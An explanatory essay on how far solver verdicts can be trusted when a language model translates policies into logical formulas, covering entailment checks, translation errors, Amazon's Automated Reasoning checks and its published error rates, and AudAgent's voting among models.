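# Can a solver's SAT or UNSAT verdict be trusted when a language model wrote the constraints?

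## How a language model and a solver check text against a policy

Automated policy checking uses computers to decide whether a case or a claim fits a written policy, law or contract. One approach, which took its present form around 2023, combines a large language model with a solver. The language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads the document and writes its rules as logical formulas, a step researchers call autoformalisation. The solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, then works out what follows from the rules. Language models handle loosely worded text well, but they make mistakes in long chains of reasoning and may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A solver can't read English, but it reasons exactly from formulas, apart from rare software bugs.

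Amazon Web Services offers the public a checker of this kind, which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Throughout the paper, they are concerned that a company chatbot might wrongly tell a customer that a refund is due. In *ATA* (2025), Peer and Stabinger use the same design to check whether an insurance contract covers a customer's claim. Both systems support their verdicts with a logical derivation, but the derivation starts from the formulas rather than the document. If the language model has left out an exception or misread a limit, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong rules, and its verdict will not reveal the mistake.

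### From text to verdict

A one-sentence expense policy is enough to show the steps: "Meals over $50 need a manager's approval, unless a client is present; no meal may exceed $200." The language model starts by declaring variables, each with a type and a short description in English. Here it needs *amount*, the price of the meal in dollars; *approved*, which is true if a manager approved the meal; and *client*, which is true if a client was present. It then writes the rules in terms of those variables:

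(amount > 50 and not client) → approved

amount ≤ 200

The arrow means "if … then". The variables and rules make up the policy model. The extractor is the language model that produces them, together with its prompt and settings. Amazon's service stores the rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. SMT-LIB puts the operator first, so the cap becomes `(<= amount 200)`.

Translating even this short sentence into formulas requires some choices. The formulas apply the client exception to the approval requirement, not to the cap, as the semicolon suggests. They also treat the meaning of one meal as clear, although the policy doesn't say whether six people eating together have one meal or six. A human reader may never notice this ambiguity, but whoever writes the formula settles it.

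Extraction happens once for each document, so a person can review the policy model before anyone relies on it. Each incoming case then needs a second translation. "I took a client to lunch for $70 and didn't ask my manager" becomes *amount = 70*, *client = true*, *approved = false*. A chatbot's claim that "a $120 meal needs approval" becomes *amount = 120 → approved*. Peer and Stabinger use a large reasoning model for the contract and a smaller, faster one for individual insurance claims, because they consider picking out people, events and relations easier. The system then sends the rules and the translated case to the solver as a query and turns the answer into a verdict the user can read.

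### SAT, UNSAT and entailment

A set of formulas is satisfiable, or SAT, if some assignment of values to the variables makes every formula true, and unsatisfiable, or UNSAT, if no assignment does. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives two small examples. The formula "(p or q) and (not p or r)" is SAT because it is true when p and r are true and q is false. The formula "(p or q) and not p and not q" is UNSAT because its last two parts require p and q to be false, which makes "p or q" false. Solvers that can handle numbers and other types as well as truth values are called SMT solvers, for "satisfiability modulo theories". Z3, from Microsoft, is a common choice.

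A SAT answer normally comes with a satisfying assignment. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) explains that for an UNSAT answer, the user can ask for an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that conflict on their own. If a query is too hard, the solver returns UNKNOWN, which supports neither conclusion.

Checking whether a meal fits the policy is the simpler kind of query. The system checks whether the rules and the facts can all be true together. For the $70 client lunch they can, so the answer is SAT and the lunch is within the policy. Without the client, the answer is UNSAT. The core then contains the approval rule and the facts, but not the cap, which isn't part of the conflict.

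Checking a claim takes a small detour. A set of formulas entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation that makes the formulas true. Nobody can go through every situation, since *amount* alone can take infinitely many values. But a claim fails to follow exactly when there is at least one counterexample, meaning a situation in which all the rules hold and the claim is false. Solvers are built to search for such a thing. So the system adds the *negation* of the claim to the rules and looks at the result:

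policy entails claim, if and only if (policy and not claim) is UNSAT

To check the claim that a $120 meal without a client needs approval, the solver tests the claim's negation, a $120 meal with no client and no approval, against the policy. The approval rule excludes that case, so the solver returns UNSAT, and the claim follows from the policy. The broader claim that any $120 meal needs approval does not follow. Its negation is a $120 meal without approval, which leaves *client* open. The solver sets *client* to true and returns SAT, and the resulting case is a counterexample to the claim. Peer and Stabinger use the same test to decide insurance claims. They add "this is not covered" to the contract terms and the facts, and UNSAT proves that the contract covers the event.

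The meaning of a verdict therefore depends on the question the system put to the solver. UNSAT means that the employee's receipt fails its check, but that the chatbot's claim passes. UNSAT can also show that two translations of the same rule are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses the solver to search for a situation in which two formulas differ, and UNSAT certifies that there is none.

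A SAT result on a claim query can mean either that the claim is false or that the policy leaves it undecided. Amazon's service tells these apart by also testing whether the rules entail the claim's opposite. It labels the claim Invalid if they do and Satisfiable if they entail neither. Missing facts also limit what SAT shows. Suppose a receipt shows a $120 meal, no manager approved it, and the employee has not mentioned whether a client was there. The rules and the facts are SAT because the solver can fill in that a client was there. The result shows only that at least one way of filling in the missing fact would comply with the policy.

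### Which verdict survives a translation error

The formulas so far have been right. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists several ways language models get them wrong. For example, a model may leave out part of a sentence when formalising it. The meal policy has two parts that are obvious candidates for this error.

Suppose the extractor drops the client exception, leaving the approval rule as *amount > 50 → approved*. The unapproved $70 client lunch then conflicts with the rules, so the solver returns UNSAT and the system rejects a meal that the policy permits. The extracted rule is too strong because it rules out situations that the text allows. Suppose instead that the extractor keeps the exception but drops the cap. A $250 dinner with a manager's approval then satisfies every extracted rule, so the solver returns SAT and the system passes a meal that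 the policy forbids. These extracted rules are too weak. In both cases, the solver's verdict is correct for the formulas it received.

A false approval, in which a case or claim passes although it does not fit the policy, can come from rules that are too weak or too strong, depending on the query. When the query is about a meal, weak rules are generally the dangerous ones and strong rules are merely annoying, but the reverse is true when the query is about a claim. Leaving out the client exception makes the rules too strong. The false claim that any $120 meal needs approval then passes the entailment test, because the exception was its counterexample, and the system certifies a false statement about the policy. Leaving out the cap makes the rules too weak, so the true claim that no permitted meal exceeds $200 fails the test, and the system only fails to confirm something true.

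A general rule covers all these cases. Let T be the formulas a faithful translation would contain, E the formulas the extractor produced, and Q whatever the system adds to them, such as the facts of a case or the negation of a claim.

If E is weaker than T, every situation that T allows, E also allows. If the solver finds E and Q together UNSAT, no situation satisfies both. Any situation that satisfied T and Q would also satisfy E and Q, so T and Q must be UNSAT too, and the verdict holds for the true policy. A SAT verdict is not guaranteed to hold, because the situation the solver found may be one that E allows but T forbids, like the $250 dinner.

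If E is stronger than T, T allows every situation that E allows. Any situation the solver finds that satisfies E and Q therefore also satisfies T and Q, so a SAT verdict holds for the true policy. An UNSAT verdict may be due entirely to restrictions that are in E but not in T, as with the client lunch.

An extractor can also make both mistakes at once. If it drops the exception and the cap, the policy becomes *amount > 50 → approved*. This formula rejects the permitted client lunch and passes the forbidden $250 dinner, so neither verdict reliably applies to the original policy.

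| Extracted rules compared with the true ones | SAT | UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | may be wrong | holds for the true policy |
| Stronger | holds for the true policy | may be wrong |
| Too weak in some places, too strong in others | may be wrong | may be wrong |

The table applies when Q is a faithful translation and the query asserts the policy. An auditor might instead want to know whether a set of recorded facts *guarantees* compliance, whatever the missing details are. In that case, the query asserts the negation of the policy, and the table's entries for SAT and UNSAT swap.

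Other fields rely on the same asymmetry. *An End-to-End Theory for Compositional Symbolic Execution* (2026), a work on program analysis, sets two standards for its satisfiability check. One requires that the check never return UNSAT for a formula that some real situation satisfies, and the other requires that every SAT correspond to a real situation. For policies written in English, Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, conclude that a formula need not match the text exactly to be useful. It must be at least as strong as the text if a gatekeeper enforces it, so that no violation gets through, and no stronger than the text if somebody else relies on it as an assumption.

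The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing in which direction the extractor erred. The direction cannot be determined from the verdict, and comparing E with T would require having T, which would make E unnecessary. For a long document with dozens of rules, it seems safer to assume errors in both directions.

### Contradictory rules

A translation error can also make the rules in the policy model contradict each other. Suppose the expense handbook repeats the cap in a summary table, and this time the extractor writes the inequality backwards, as *amount > 200*. The policy model now requires every meal to cost at most $200 and also more than $200. No situation satisfies both rules, so the solver returns a definite UNSAT for every query that includes them, whether or not the expense complies with the handbook. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) shows GPT-4 making a similar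 error, reversing a constraint because it confused "below" with "above".

If the policy's constraints contradict each other, the solver returns UNSAT for every meal, so even a $10 sandwich counts as a violation. The problem is worse for claims, because UNSAT counts as proof in the entailment test, so "every meal needs approval" and "no meal needs approval" both pass. These verdicts are vacuous, meaning they are formally correct but don't depend on the case being checked.

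A contradiction this complete is easy to catch. The system sends the rules to the solver on their own, with no case attached, and UNSAT exposes the problem. Contradictions confined to one corner of the policy survive that test. An and colleagues met one in the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The document states near the beginning that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Further on, it lists special circumstances in which they do, and being denied boarding is one of them. The extractor turned the opening statement into a rule without exceptions and the later passage into a separate rule:

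(flight operated and passenger did not travel) → no refund

passenger denied boarding → refund

The two rules are satisfiable together, since anyone who took the flight satisfies both. But they contradict each other for a passenger who was denied boarding and whose plane left without them, so the solver can prove both that this passenger is due a refund and that they are not. Amazon's service tests the facts against the rules before it considers the claim. If they conflict, it returns the label Impossible along with the rules responsible, as it did here. In this case study the label consistently indicated inconsistent rules, and a recurring cause was an exception in a different section of the document from the rule it modified. As with the meal policy, the extractor had left the exception out of the rule. The check caught the error only because the extractor had also translated the exception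 as a separate rule. If it had skipped that passage altogether, the rules would have been consistent but wrong, and the check would have passed.

Verdicts can also be vacuous in the opposite way, when the rules are so weak that nearly every case is SAT. Similarly, a program can pass verification against a specification that requires almost nothing.

### Solver, encoding and translation

A wrong verdict can come from the solver, the human-written code that prepares its queries, or the language model's translation. Engineers have good ways to deal with errors in the solver and the code.

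*Once4All* (2025), which tests solvers with generated formulas, found four soundness bugs, the kind that can make an answer wrong, in the solvers Z3 and cvc5. Some of the bugs it found in Z3 had gone unnoticed for over six years. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that such bugs matter more for UNSAT than for SAT, because an UNSAT verdict alone gives a reader nothing to check, while anyone can check a SAT answer by putting the solver's values into the formulas.

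The remedy is a certificate, a list of reasoning steps so small that a simple program can check each one. Philipp illustrates this with four constraints: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". If x is false, the first constraint requires y to be true and the second requires it to be false, so x must be true. But then the third requires y to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, so the four constraints can't all be satisfied. A checker that only follows such steps doesn't have to search, which keeps it small enough to be formally proved correct. Philipp's system accepted an UNSAT from Z3 only if a verified checker accepted the certificate, and it certified all 3,726 queries from 20 software packages. The certificate format was built to cover those packages, so the result doesn't show how well the system would handle arbitrary formulas. The rules of an expense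 policy are very simple for a solver, though, and solver bugs are probably a minor part of the risk there.

The code around the solver can be wrong too. The strongest work on this problem deals with policies that people write in a formal language from the start. Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, which determine who may do what in an application. To analyse a Cedar policy, a program has to encode it as solver formulas, and subtle mistakes in the encoding can make the analysis wrong without any warning. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how Amazon ruled out such mistakes with proofs in Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs mechanically.

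One of the verified analyses checks whether a policy denies every request. The solver receives a formula describing a request that the policy allows, so UNSAT means that the policy denies everything. Torlak's example policy lets all users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses. The query is SAT, and the system converts the solver's values into a concrete request, in which a user named Alice takes a course called "Lean 101". Assuming the solver is correct, two theorems establish that no well-formed request is allowed when the analysis finds that the policy denies everything, and that the policy allows any request the analysis produces as a counterexample. The proofs took 505 hours of work, compared with 158 for the code they verify, and writing them exposed bugs in the encoding.

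Such proofs are possible because Cedar has an exact definition that gives a yes or no answer for any policy and request, and Torlak could prove that the formulas always agree with it. A rule like "Meals over $50 need a manager's approval, unless a client is present" has no such definition, so a language model's translation of it into formulas can't be proved correct in the same way. Philipp describes the same limit in program verification, where tools can prevent tampering with a specification after its approval, but only a human reviewer can judge whether it means what its author intended.

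The first systems of this design did little to check the translation. In 2023 three groups of researchers had language models translate logic puzzles and word problems for a solver. Pan and colleagues, with Logic-LM, sent the solver's error messages back to the model for repair. On questions from the American law school admission test, repair raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 32.6% to 39.8%, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. Pan and colleagues observed that error messages help make a formula valid, but not necessarily correct. In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues promised correct answers only "with respect to the parsed specification". Their system abstained when the formulas contradicted each other or allowed several answers, but on a hard set of arithmetic problems 20.6% of its results were still wrong answers that had passed every filter. In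 *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues sampled ten translations, discarded those with syntax errors and took a majority vote over the solver's answers, without comparing the formulas. In one failure, a model translated "Nazi German politician" as a single symbol, so the prover could not derive that the man was German.

Models have improved greatly since then, but a formula that passes a syntax check can still be a wrong translation. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models from different families both judged that it matched the original. For one system, an agent equipped with tools, 87.2% of the statements compiled but only 57.7% passed the full test. Human reviewers checked all of that agent's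 rejected translations and attributed 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap to real translation errors. The gap was only 1.3 points for the best of the eight, so how reliably compiling indicates a faithful translation depends heavily on the system.

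## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: three translations compared by a solver

A syntax check can miss wrong translations, so Amazon's service compares what translations mean. It has several language models translate the same sentence and uses a solver to check whether the results are equivalent. The service accepts a translation by consensus, when several models have produced equivalent ones.

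Automated Reasoning checks is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to companies that run chatbots. An and colleagues call it ARc. Nearly all of them work at AWS, so their error rates are the developer's own measurements. CAV's *Accepted Papers* lists their work among the industrial reports and case studies for its 2026 conference on computer-aided verification.

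### One policy model for every answer

The first half of ARc runs once per document. It splits the text into passages. A language model then picks out the statements in them that can become formulas, and writes types, variables and rules. If the syntax is invalid, the model gets the error message and tries again.

ARc then joins the passages into one policy model. Two passages may have produced different variables for the same thing, so ARc turns each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It merges variables whose embeddings are close and renames variables that share a name but have embeddings that are far apart. This step can introduce new errors. If ARc merged the delay at departure with the delay at arrival, every rule about one would become a rule about both. If it left two variables for the same delay separate, rules that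 should work together would not affect each other.

The customer can check the result before using it. A linter, a program that looks for common defects, reports unused variables and contradictory rules. The customer can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in plain "if … then" English, which is generated from fixed templates because a language model might misstate the formula. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or have the solver generate situations from the rules and then mark which ones should be possible. A mismatch on a written question could come from either translation, but a mismatch on a generated situation must come from the policy model, because no language model translated anything for that test.

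AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a fidelity report. The report links each rule to the sentences in the source document that support it, and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how closely they match it. All of this review is optional.

### Three translations of each answer

The second half runs whenever the chatbot answers a question. A language model translates the question and answer into pairs. Each pair has a premise P, which contains the facts assumed in the text, and a conclusion C, which is the claim that is supposed to follow from them. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise *fund ≥ 50* and the conclusion *entry allowed*. The language model may use only the variables in the policy model, and one answer can yield several pairs.

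Three models do this independently in the standard setup. For each pair, the solver then computes a confidence score:

confidence(P, C) = (number of translations that entail P → C and do not entail "not P") ÷ (number of translations)

The condition about "not P" prevents vacuous agreement. A translation that makes P impossible entails "if P, then C" for every C, so without the condition it would count as support for any conclusion.

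The score measures entailment, so a translation can support a pair without matching it. Suppose an employee says they ate without a client, and the chatbot replies that their $120 meal needs approval. Two models write *(amount = 120 and not client) → approved*. The third omits the client and writes *amount = 120 → approved*. This broader claim entails the narrower one, so the narrower pair scores 3/3. The broader pair scores only 1/3, because the other two translations don't cover meals with a client.

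The default threshold is 3/3. A pair that falls below it gets the label TranslationAmbiguous, and the customer sees two competing translations along with a situation that fits one but not the other. AWS lets customers lower the threshold, which produces more verdicts and a higher risk of wrong ones. Pairs that meet it go to the solver, which compares them with the policy model and returns the first finding that applies:

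| Finding | What the solver established |
|---|---|
| Impossible | The rules contradict the premise |
| Invalid | The rules and the premise entail that the conclusion is false |
| Valid | The rules and the premise entail the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | The rules and the premise entail neither the conclusion nor its opposite |

Some text never reaches this stage. The service labels it TooComplex if it is too long, or NoTranslations if it doesn't fit the policy model's variables. If an answer produces several findings, the service reports the worst one as the overall result. In the meal example, the narrower pair would be Valid, but the answer as a whole would count as ambiguous.

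ARc checks claims, so the dangerous kind of policy model is one that is too strong.

An and colleagues illustrate the findings with a park's price list. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits in lots of five at 60 cents each. Each credit counts as a dollar toward up to half the admission fee, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough.

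Without credits the visit costs $35.75, so the chatbot seems to be right. With 15 credits, the senior gives up part of the discount but pays only $35.34. ARc returned Satisfiable and gave one scenario in which the senior gets in and one in which they don't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid when they read the policy directly. They considered credits but dismissed them without calculating the price.

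The solver was better at the arithmetic, but its result depends on the translation of the tax clause. The $35.34 includes tax only on the money the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full admission fee, the same 15 credits would leave the senior 54 cents short.

A Valid finding also covers only what the policy model has variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is genuine, ARc may find the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, and AWS advises customers to treat untranslated premises as a warning. Comparing three translations doesn't help here, because none of the translators has a variable for whether the note is genuine.

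### Soundness, precision and recall

To measure the error rate, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. It supplied 377 correct answers and 14 questions that the documents don't answer. The researchers made 172 faulty answers mechanically, by removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory answers. ARc checked all 563 items against policy models that nobody had reviewed. It checked each item three times, because a language model's output varies from run to run, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

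With a single translation, ARc approved 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. When all three translations had to agree, it approved 169 correct answers and 10 wrong ones.

An and colleagues sum this up as 99.4% "soundness". In logic, a sound procedure never proves anything false. Here the word stands for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (false approvals ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

The 1,689 decisions include 1,510 in which ARc approved nothing, so the measure rewards a checker for withholding approval. A checker that never approved an answer would score 100%, and one that approved every answer would still score 67%, because two thirds of the answers in this test were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also report recall, the share of correct answers that the checker approves. With three translations agreeing, recall was 14.9%.

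Precision is the share of approvals that are right. It was 169 out of 179, or 94.4%, so 5.6% of the Valid verdicts were wrong. That 5.6% is this test's estimate of the residual risk, the probability that an accepted verdict is still wrong after all the checks have passed. An and colleagues chose soundness as their main measure after talking to customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. Soundness is useful for planning a service, but someone deciding whether to rely on a Valid verdict needs the precision.

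The other methods in the comparison mostly approved far more answers:

| Method | Correct approvals | False approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| ARc, two of three agreeing | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, all three agreeing | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Model as judge, three unanimous votes | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
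| Model as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

The judges are language models that read the document and the answer and give a verdict without using formulas. SelfCheckGPT checks whether an answer is consistent with others sampled from a model. Only ARc and LINC, the 2023 system that takes a majority vote over a solver's answers, reached the 99% soundness target.

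ARc and the judges differ little in precision. The judge with extended thinking approved 3.7 times as many correct answers as ARc, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% for ARc. That judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have surpassed, but better models would presumably improve ARc's translations too. ARc has another advantage that these figures don't capture. Each of its approvals comes with the rules and the translation behind it, so a person can find the error when an approval is wrong.

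LINC made one false approval, but it failed to formalise 696 of the 1,689 items and approved only 76. So few approvals can't show that LINC's approvals are more reliable than ARc's.

An and colleagues argue that low recall is acceptable because it leads to more deferrals, not more failures. When the checker withholds approval from a correct answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to an employee. A bank has a much more serious problem if its chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest.

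However, ARc approved only about 11% of the answers in the test, so whoever handles the deferred answers still has nearly all of the original work to do. Of the 1,510 answers it did not approve, 962 (64%) were correct, compared with 67% of all answers in the test, so a missing approval is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

Automatic revision could reduce that work. An and colleagues collected customer policies from six businesses, had people refine the policy models, and used a language model to rewrite rejected answers based on ARc's feedback. After three rounds, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers. For these, the feedback includes one scenario that makes the answer true and one that makes it false, which the language model can use to identify the missing condition.

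But ARc itself assigns the Valid label after revision, and each round gives a wrong answer another chance to receive it. On the ConditionalQA items, up to ten rounds of revision raised the number of Valid answers from 55 to 123. An and colleagues then had other checkers judge the revised answers. From the rates they report, the panel of three model judges rejected about 53 of the 123, and a judge using prompts from the FACTS Grounding benchmark rejected about 32. These judges make many mistakes, and the panel rejects most correct answers, so the rejections don't measure how many errors ARc made. But they make it unsafe to assume that the 5.6% still applies after revision.

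AWS advertises a different figure for the service, "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The claim appears in its August 2025 launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, and again in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. Neither announcement names a test set. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, restricts the figure to "unambiguous translations" and refers back to the launch.

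The claim doesn't match the results of the ConditionalQA test, but it may rest on other data, in which case the test can neither confirm nor refute it. Only soundness reaches 99% in that test. Accuracy, which normally means the share of all decisions that are right, was 42.4% for ARc with three agreeing translations, because the service withheld approval from so many correct answers. "Detecting correct responses" sounds like recall, which was 14.9%.

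### How the error rate depends on the chatbot

The 5.6% also depends on how often the chatbot is right in the first place. If nearly all of its answers are correct, there are few wrong ones for ARc to approve by mistake. Let v be the share of correct answers, r the share of those that ARc approves (14.9%) and f the share of wrong answers that it approves (10 of 558, or 1.8%). The wrong share of Valid verdicts is then:

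(1 − v) × f ÷ [(1 − v) × f + v × r]

For 10,000 answers, this gives:

| Chatbot's correct answers | Correct approvals | False approvals | Wrong share of approvals | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,345 | 18 | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| 67%, as in the test | 1,001 | 59 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 747 | 90 | 11% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 149 | 161 | 52% | 98.4% |

Soundness barely changes between the first row and the last, but Valid verdicts go from being right almost always to no more than about half the time. A company therefore can't tell how far to trust a Valid verdict from its checker's soundness alone. It also needs to estimate how often its chatbot is wrong on the kinds of questions its customers ask.

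The calculation assumes that r and f are the same for every chatbot. That is doubtful, because nearly all the wrong answers in the test were made by mechanically altering correct ones. An and colleagues warn that such changes may not capture the errors language models make in practice. A reversed claim is probably easier to catch than a plausible answer that is wrong because of a clause on another page, but nobody has measured the difference for ARc.

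### What agreement among the translators achieved

Requiring three translations to agree cut false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Some of the improvement comes from approving less. If ARc had kept its single translations and discarded approvals at random until 179 of the 344 were left, about 14 false approvals would have remained, and soundness would have been 99.2%, enough to meet the target. That random cut would have removed about 13 false approvals, while requiring agreement removed 17, so only about four of those removals are evidence that disagreement among the models picks out wrong translations.

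Precision is a fairer measure because cutting approvals at random doesn't change it on average. The share of Valid verdicts that were wrong fell from 7.8% with one translation to 5.6% with three, but with so few false approvals, this difference could easily be chance. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues reported the same test on 522 items in the first version of the paper, in November 2025. A single translation gave 332 correct and 22 false approvals, while three agreeing translations gave 163 and 13, so the share that were wrong rose from 6.2% to 7.4%. Together, the two versions show that consensus makes ARc approve far fewer items, but they leave open whether the remaining approvals are more reliable.

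This may seem surprising, since three models should rarely make the same mistake by accident. A rough calculation shows how rarely. With one translation, ARc wrongly approved 27 of the 558 non-valid items, or 4.8%. If three translations went wrong independently at that rate, all three would fail together on about 0.01% of items:

558 × (27/558)³ ≈ 0.06

So the test should have produced no unanimous false approvals at all, and it produced ten.

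The comparison is crude because the three models may have different error rates, some items are harder for every model, and the 558 decisions are 186 items checked three times. An item with a wrong label would also look like a unanimous mistake. But different error rates and repeated runs can't plausibly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The failures are not independent, so the usual formulas for the reliability of a majority vote would greatly overestimate it here.

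One likely reason is that the three models translate the answer separately, but the solver checks all three translations against the same policy model, which ARc extracted only once. If that extraction dropped the client exception from the meal policy, all three models can correctly translate the claim that any $120 meal needs approval, and the Valid verdict will still be wrong. Their agreement is good evidence of what the chatbot's sentence means, but not that the policy model is correct.

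The other possibility is that all three models mistranslated the answer in the same way, which comparing their translations can't reveal either. An and colleagues don't say how many of the ten false approvals came from each cause. This matters for improving the service, because more translators, or more varied ones, could help only with the second cause. One way to find out would be to correct the policy models by hand and run the same test again.

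### A refund policy before and after human review

In a similar small-scale test, An and colleagues compared the model ARc first extracted from Ryanair's refund policy with a version that people had revised for several hours. They collected 62 test items, some copied from the policy, some generated by a language model and some written by three people. They labeled 44 of the items as valid by hand.

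| Policy model | Correct approvals | False approvals | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 11 | 2 | 25.0% |
| After review | 20 | 0 | 45.5% |

Unlike a stricter consensus threshold, the review increased correct approvals while removing the false ones. This is because a mistake in a rule can affect every question about that rule, both by letting wrong answers through and by blocking correct ones.

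The contradiction over passengers who were denied boarding is a case in point. It made ARc label even a correct answer Impossible, and the chatbot could not have fixed this by rewording its answer. In the revision experiments, no answer with an Impossible finding became Valid within five rounds, whereas 83% of those with an Invalid finding did. Somebody has to change the rule, for instance by writing the exception into it:

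(flight operated and passenger did not travel and *not denied boarding*) → no refund

The reviewers also found passages where the policy itself was unclear. It says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is at least five hours late, but not whether this includes passengers who took the late flight. Either formula would be a reasonable translation:

delay ≥ 5 → refund

(delay ≥ 5 and passenger did not travel) → refund

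If Ryanair means the second, the first is too strong, and ARc would certify a refund for somebody who flew. A better language model would not solve this, because the text doesn't contain the answer and only the airline can decide. The reviewers were also unsure whether the policy covered a death on the day of travel or only one before it.

In Werner's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), Byron Cook, a co-author of the paper and a vice president at Amazon, lists both difficulties among the biggest challenges: getting autoformalisation right and getting groups of people to agree on what their rules mean.

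The result after review, 20 approvals and no errors, looks perfect, but 20 is a small number. Suppose that a share p of all Valid verdicts is wrong. The chance of seeing no errors in 20 independent verdicts is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The data are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, well above the 5.6% that ARc reached on the ConditionalQA test without review. The reviewers would have needed 52 approvals without an error to bring this upper bound below 5.6%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

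Even the 14% bound is optimistic, because the reviewers ran some of the test items while correcting the rules and held back only about a third. If a third of the 20 approvals, about seven, came from the held-back items, the bound for those alone is around 35%. The drop from two errors to none is also weak evidence that review helped. If two errors fell at random among the 33 approvals in the table, both would be among the unreviewed model's 13 about 15% of the time. The contradiction and the unclear clauses are better evidence for review than the error counts, because they are specific defects that people found and could correct.

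Review also gets harder as documents grow. An and colleagues ran the extractor on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. A person can read each rule but will struggle to see how they interact. Numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalise without human help, so the documents that most need a reviewer often take the longest to review.

*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two AWS tools that automate part of the work. One changes a policy model until it passes the customer's tests, and the other rewrites variable descriptions so that translators disagree less often. AWS says the customer still approves the changes.

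Both tools should make the service more useful, but they also make its built-in warning signs less informative. Once a tool has adjusted the rules to pass a set of tests, passing them is no longer strong evidence that the rest of the policy is correct, so the customer needs new tests. A clearer variable description makes the models agree even when the description is wrong. If it defines a delay by the scheduled arrival time, but the policy uses the departure time, all three models will probably use arrival.

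The newest Amazon product with this design, AWS Greenlight, checks the actions of AI agents and is available as a preview. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), a language model drafts the rules from a company's documents and logs, automated reasoning flags rules that conflict, and a team approves the result. Greenlight then blocks any action that breaks a rule, while Automated Reasoning checks return only findings and leave the decision to the customer's software.

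Greenlight checks actions rather than claims, so the dangerous mistake is now a rule that is too weak or missing. Before accepting a change, the team can see a list of the past actions it would have blocked, which is a good way to notice a rule that is too strong. A missing rule blocks nothing, so the team will find it only by looking for actions that should be on the list but aren't. Greenlight limits the damage by denying access to every tool the team has not allowed, but a forbidden action can still pass if it uses an allowed tool.

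## AudAgent: voting among language models and the probability that the majority is right

Amazon's service requires three translations to agree, but ten wrong answers passed its test. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) offers a formula for how much to trust such agreement. The paper's tool, AudAgent, monitors an AI agent as it works and checks whether the agent handles personal data as the provider's privacy policy allows.

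### Five-part records and a vote

A language model first turns the privacy policy into records, one for each type of data. Each record lists the type of data, how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, which third parties receive it and how long the company keeps it. A second prompt reduces some of these entries to a few fixed values. For example, collection becomes "direct" or "indirect", and the purpose becomes "relevant" or "irrelevant".

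Several models do this separately. AudAgent merges the records that come from the same passage, counts how many models produced each one and keeps those with enough votes. This comparison is much looser than Amazon's equivalence test. If one model reads a sentence as letting the company keep data for 30 days and another reads it as setting no limit, their records still count as two votes for the same item. The vote shows that the models found a rule in that passage, but they may have understood it differently.

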